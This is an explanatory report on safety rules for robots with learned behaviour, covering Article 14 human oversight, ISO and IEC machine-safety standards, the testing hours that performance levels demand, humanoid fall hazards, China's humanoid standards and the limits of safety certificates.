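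A defender of Article 14 can reply that it doesn't require a person to prevent every accident in real time. Oversight measures have to be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and its context, and the Act has separate requirements for risk management, accuracy and robustness. Machinery law requires emergency stop devices to back up other protective measures, not replace them. On this reading, automatic systems have to protect the worker who steps out from behind the shelf, and people oversee problems that develop more slowly. For example, a supervisor could notice that the detector often misses people in dark coats and take the robots out of service.

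This reply is convincing within its scope, but it means Article 14 adds almost no protection for the worker in the last second before a collision. If the detector in version B is the only thing that stops the robot, a stop button does not make up for the detector's misses. The company would need a more reliable detector, a second independent sensor or a lower speed.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), by Sarah Sterz and colleagues, offers a way to check the slower kind of oversight. They argue that an overseer needs enough power to change what the system does, suitable access to information about it, enough self-control and fitting intentions. A warehouse supervisor who sees only a green light for each robot can stop one but lacks the information to know when to do so. Records of near misses would help, as would the authority to halt the robots without justifying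 the lost output.

Green proposes that institutions should have to show that people can perform the oversight before relying on it. The warehouse company could test this by secretly switching a test robot to a worse detector, with a dummy in place of a worker, and measuring how often and how quickly supervisors notice. The delegated acts could require such evidence. If they only repeat the wording of Article 14, a maker might try to comply with a dashboard, a warning about over-reliance and a stop button, without testing whether a supervisor can use them in time.

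## Technical standards for robots with learned behaviour

European law requires machines to be safe but mostly leaves numerical limits, such as how often a person-detector may fail, to technical standards. These are documents in which experts agree on requirements, definitions or test methods for a type of product. Many robot standards come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose committees include robot makers, safety engineers and testing companies.

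Standards are normally voluntary. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at A3, a US trade association for automation, told ZDNet Korea (2026) that companies nevertheless have little choice once customers or regulators ask for certification. Countries can adopt an ISO standard as their own. ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, became ANSI R15.06 in the United States and CSA Z434 in Canada, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit*. In the EU, a maker that doesn't follow a harmonised standard has no presumption of conformity and must show by other means that its machine is safe.

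### From a hazard to a performance level

Classical machine safety begins with a list of hazards. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a paper-cutting guillotine. The operator positions a stack of paper by hand, a clamping bar presses it down, and a knife cuts it. The bar can crush a hand, the moving knife can sever one, and the knife can cut the operator even when it is at rest.

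Designers first remove hazards through the machine's construction. When the guillotine's knife is at rest, the clamping bar covers it, so people need no further protection from it. Designers can't make the bar and the moving knife harmless without making the machine useless, so the control system has to keep people away from them. One safety function uses two-hand controls to keep the operator's hands outside the danger zone during a cut, and another uses a light curtain to stop the cut if someone else reaches in.

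ISO 13849-1, the general standard for safety functions in machine controls, grades them from a to e by how often they may fail dangerously. Designers find the level they need by answering three questions:

- Could the injury be irreversible, such as the loss of a hand?
- Is someone in the danger zone for long periods, or more often than about once every 15 minutes?
- Could the person still get out of the way?

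The guillotine gets the worst answer to all three questions, so its safety functions need level e. If the operator had a realistic chance of avoiding the knife, level d would be enough.

Engineers show that a light curtain meets level d or e by calculating its failure rate from data on its parts, because measuring the rate by observation would take centuries. A part with a mean time to dangerous failure of 100 years, for example, fails dangerously about 1.1 times per million hours, which is slightly too often for level d. Designers can reach d by using two such parts in separate channels, either of which can stop the machine, and adding automatic tests that detect when one has failed. They also have to guard against anything that could disable both channels at once, such as overheating.

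This calculation covers random hardware failures. Software errors are systematic faults, which are present from the start and recur whenever the same conditions do. ISO 13849-1 deals with them through the development process, in which engineers write a specification, break it down into modules, and check each stage against the one before. A neural network that fails to recognise a crouching worker also has a systematic fault, but nobody wrote a specification of what a worker looks like in every position. *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), published by DGUV, the German accident insurers' association, notes that the standard's software section has no specific requirements for AI.

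### Why testing takes three million hours

If a maker can't calculate a network's failure rate or check its development against a specification, it might try to establish the rate by testing. Suppose a robot fails dangerously at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The chance that it gets through $T$ hours without a dangerous failure is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To rule out a rate of $\lambda$ or more with 95% confidence, the test has to be long enough that a robot with that rate would have at most a 5% chance of passing:

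$$e^{-\lambda T} \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T \ge \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

Level d allows at most one dangerous failure per million hours. By the statistical rule of three, a test must run for about 3 million hours without a failure to show that a robot meets this limit. That would take one robot running non-stop more than 340 years, or a thousand identical robots 125 days.

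| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 1,000 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1.25 days |
| b | 3 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 12.5 days |
| c | 1 to 3 in a million | 1 million | 42 days |
| d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 3 million | 125 days |
| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3.4 years |

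The first two columns follow the limits Hauke and colleagues give. The other two show how long a test would take to rule out a rate above each level's upper limit.

A large company could perhaps run the test for 125 days. But a single dangerous failure in that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours, or 198 days. Fixing the fault would also create a new version of the network with no test hours. A company that retrained its network every week would need almost 18,000 robots to finish the test before the next version replaced it. The hours also count only if the robots encounter the same mix of situations as in normal use. A robot that spends the night alone in a locked warehouse adds eight hours to the total without testing whether it can detect a person.

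The warehouse robot with a learned person-detector shows how far a seemingly good network can be from level d. It encountered 200 approaching people a day and missed one in 10,000. If each miss counts as a dangerous failure, that is

$$\frac{200 \times 0.0001}{24} \approx 0.00083$$

failures per hour, more than 800 times the limit for level d and too many even for level a. To meet level d, the detector could miss no more than about one person in 8 million. Its maker would have to record 25 million approaches without a miss to show this.

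Simulated hours are much cheaper than hours on a real robot, but they count as evidence only if the simulation reproduces the situations in which the network fails. So for now, the practical solution is usually the Simplex pattern, in which a separate controller, checked by conventional methods, stops the robot, so the learned policy needs no performance level.

### Robots that fall when the power is cut

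This solution assumes that the separate controller has a safe action to take. For most machines, that action is to cut the power. If gravity would then move a part, designers add a brake or valve to hold it. The 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 requires them to specify how the machine behaves when it loses energy. A humanoid robot is harder to make safe by cutting the power because it stays upright only by constantly adjusting its balance. Brakes in its joints would hold its pose, but the robot could still topple.

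A rough calculation shows the danger. If a robot of height $L$ falls like a rigid rod, its potential energy turns into rotation, and the top of its head reaches the floor at a speed of

$$v = \sqrt{3gL}.$$

For a robot 1.7 m tall, this is about 7 m/s, or 25 km/h. By comparison, the reduced-speed function in ISO 10218 limits an industrial robot to 0.25 m/s. A humanoid whose joints went limp would crumple and probably land more slowly, but it could still injure someone standing next to it.

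An emergency stop can make a humanoid robot fall, because it ends with the power off. IEC 60204-1, the standard for machines' electrical equipment, lets the stop either cut the power at once or bring the machine to a controlled halt first. A humanoid could use the controlled halt to sit or kneel before it loses power, provided that it has enough time and its balance control still works.

For a less urgent stop, such as when a person comes near, the robot could stay powered and stand still. The person's safety then depends on the balance controller, which becomes part of the safety function. If that controller is a learned policy, as it is in many recent walking robots, the manufacturer again has to show that a policy it can't inspect has a very low failure rate. A separate safety controller would help only if it could also keep the robot standing or lower it safely to the ground.

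### Which standard applies to a humanoid

ISO 10218, whose new edition appeared in February 2025, covers industrial robots, which mostly stand on a fixed base. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that the previous edition required level d for all safety functions. The new one lists nearly every function of a robot application and gives each a default level. A protective stop, triggered by devices such as light curtains, must reach level d, while the emergency stop needs only level c. Designers can depart from the defaults if they do a more thorough risk assessment. Level b is usually enough for very weak robots that pose no significant hazard.

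The new edition also sets limits on force and pressure for robots that may touch people. It distinguishes contact that clamps a body part from contact that only pushes it away. These limits are hard to apply to a humanoid that falls on someone, because the person may be trapped under the robot's whole weight.

ISO is therefore writing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1. Franklin told ZDNet Korea that the industry struggles to agree on what a humanoid is, because designs have different numbers of arms and legs and some have wheels. The committee instead grouped robots by what happens when they lose power. According to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, the standard will cover robots that need active control to stay balanced, including two-legged, four-legged and wheeled ones. It will apply only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict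 public access.

The scope also excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control, so a fully remote-controlled humanoid would fall outside it. Nor does it cover the hazards of handling molten metal or acids, or of working in nuclear facilities, although these are among the jobs people would most like robots to do. A second part will cover how companies integrate such robots into their workplaces.

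ISO approved the project in May 2025, and more than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part. Franklin expected publication in about May 2028. By June 2026, the text had reached the committee-draft stage, when national standards bodies comment on it. It still needs a wider round of comments and voting, then final approval, so its requirements may change considerably. DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability* lists a project to adopt it as a European and German standard.

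A humanoid that works among the public, such as in a hotel, comes under a different standard, ISO 13482 for service robots. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* describes a new edition that covers personal and commercial uses and sets conditions for physical contact with people. The new edition had reached the final approval phase by June 2026.

| Standard | Robots it covers | State |
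|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025 | Industrial robots and the installations built around them | Published in February 2025 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Balancing robots in workplaces closed to the public | Committee draft, with publication planned for about May 2028 |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots, including those used among the public | 2014 edition published, new edition awaiting approval |

A maker that sells the same humanoid to a factory and a hotel may therefore have to meet two standards. The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, about 16 months before ISO 25785-1 is due to be published. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) summarises a guide that reviewed five ISO texts relevant to humanoids and legged robots and found that none had been published. In the meantime, makers have to work out for themselves how a walking robot can meet the law's general requirements, and assessors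 have no agreed benchmark for judging whether it does.

The new standard may also leave some of this work to makers. Novanta, which takes part in the drafting, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) that the aim is to define safety outcomes and let makers choose how to achieve them. This would keep the standard from becoming outdated as control methods change. But it would help with learned controllers only if the standard also stated what evidence is acceptable, because the difficulty is proving that the robot achieves the outcome.

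### Standards for the AI itself

ISO also works with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) on how AI fits into functional safety, the engineering of safety functions. Their technical report TR 5469 appeared in 2024. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the same text for India under the title *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

According to the text, training on more observations can make a model worse in rare but critical situations, because common cases come to dominate. If a model keeps learning in use, its behaviour gradually drifts from what engineers tested.

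The report sorts AI technologies into classes according to whether existing functional-safety standards can apply to them. It also considers how much influence the AI has on safety, so a network that only advises the safety function poses less risk than one that carries it out. It suggests measures such as a supervision function that keeps the system within safe limits, a way of switching to another controller, and several different models that check one another. Using several models helps only if they don't all make the same mistakes, and Ahmed and Begum's five policies tended to make the same ones.

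TR 5469 offers guidance but sets no requirements, as the certification company Nemko points out, so a maker can't be certified to it as it can to ISO 13849-1. ISO and IEC are developing a successor, TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. According to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, the guidance will cover both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI-controlled machine. The comment period for the third part of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, which contains the examples, closed in April 2026.

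Once finished, TS 22440 could give makers and assessors a common procedure for learned person-detectors. But anyone claiming a rate of one dangerous failure per million hours will still need evidence for it, from testing, the structure of the system, or both.

### The safety-case approach for vehicles

The standards organisation UL published UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, in 2020. Philip Koopman was its main author. The standard requires the maker to write a safety case and lists many topics it must address, such as unusual road users, sensor faults and software updates. An independent assessor then checks whether the argument and evidence hold up. The standard sets no maximum failure rate and prescribes no particular test.

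The maker also has to define indicators that show whether the assumptions in the safety case still hold once the product is in use. For example, a robotaxi company might assume that remote staff answer its cars within seconds. If it tracked waiting times, it would see this assumption fail during a power cut, even if nobody was hurt.

A safety case suits learned controllers better than a single failure rate does, because the maker can combine different kinds of evidence and has to say where each applies. But the outcome depends heavily on the assessor's judgement. Two assessors could disagree about the same safety case, whereas they should agree on whether a calculated failure rate is below one in a million.

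Large fleets can eventually accumulate the operating hours that testing lacks. If Waymo's cars averaged 20 mph over their first 127 million miles without a driver, they were on the road for more than 6 million hours. But Waymo changed its software during that time, as the school-bus recall shows, and it had to put the cars on public roads before it could collect this evidence.

The United Nations' forum for vehicle regulations writes rules that become binding in the countries that apply them. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways while the driver stays ready to take over. It originally limited them to 60 km/h but has allowed up to 130 km/h since 2023. Approval involves auditing the maker's safety management and documents and testing the system on tracks and roads. The forum had scheduled a vote for June 2026 on a broader regulation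 for automated driving, whose draft also requires a safety case and monitoring after approval. Neither text applies to factory or household robots, but they show that regulators can make a safety case a condition of approval.

### China's standards for humanoids

China presented its first national system of standards for humanoid robots in early 2026. More than 120 research institutes, companies and industrial users helped develop it. 24 Chasa's *КМГ*, a Bulgarian news report, lists the system's six parts: general standards, "brain-like" and intelligent computing, limbs and components, complete machines, applications, and safety and ethics. The computing part covers the life cycle of training data and the training and deployment of models.

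In August, the industry ministry followed this with a draft guideline, open for public comment until 23 September. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the ministry wants at least 100 key standards by 2028 and more than 200 companies using them. The standards would include methods for grading what robots can do, unique identifiers for individual robots, and requirements for factory work.

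The Chinese plan is much broader than ISO 25785-1, which covers only workplace hazards. Standards for training data could help safety assurance, because gaps in the data are a common reason for a learned policy to fail. ISO has also set up a working group on humanoid datasets. But a large part of the Chinese programme is industrial policy, meant to make parts compatible and help companies scale up production. Even a grade for capability could measure how well a robot folds laundry but not how often it falls on people. The number of standards is therefore a poor measure of how safe the robots will be.

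Both efforts are due to produce results in 2028, but deployment is moving faster. In June 2026, the Chinese ministry and the state assets regulator launched an initiative that aims to have humanoids regularly used in representative settings by the end of the year, with the capacity to deploy them on the scale of 10,000 units. According to the ministry, Chinese companies had developed more than 400 humanoid models by July.

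### What a certificate covers

Robot makers already advertise safety certificates, but these may not cover learned behaviour. In February 2026, Mantis Robotics announced in *MR-1 Robot Arm Now Certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849* (2026) that the testing company SGS Fimko had certified the MR-1, a fast industrial arm that works without a fence. Mantis says that all 47 of the arm's safety functions meet performance level d. It attributes the arm's combination of speed and safety to "Physical AI", but does not say in the announcement whether any certified function uses machine learning. If the arm detects people with range sensors and fixed rules, the certificate is no evidence that a learned detector can reach level d.

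The certificate applies only to the arm. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) states that Part 1 of ISO 10218 treats the robot as an incomplete machine. A buyer who fits a sharp tool to the arm or places it beside a walkway creates hazards that the certificate doesn't cover.

Some certificates cover only part of a standard. SGS announced an "ISO 10218 cybersecurity certification" for a series of arms from the Chinese maker Dobot, after verifying that they met the standard's cybersecurity requirements, such as access control and secure software updates. Meeting these requirements helps protect the arms against hackers, but it doesn't show that an arm stops when someone walks up to it.

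A buyer needs to know which functions an assessor checked, against which edition of the standard, and under what conditions. A performance level describes only how reliably a function does what its designers specified. For example, a humanoid's emergency stop could reach level d by reliably cutting the power, even if this almost always made the robot fall over.
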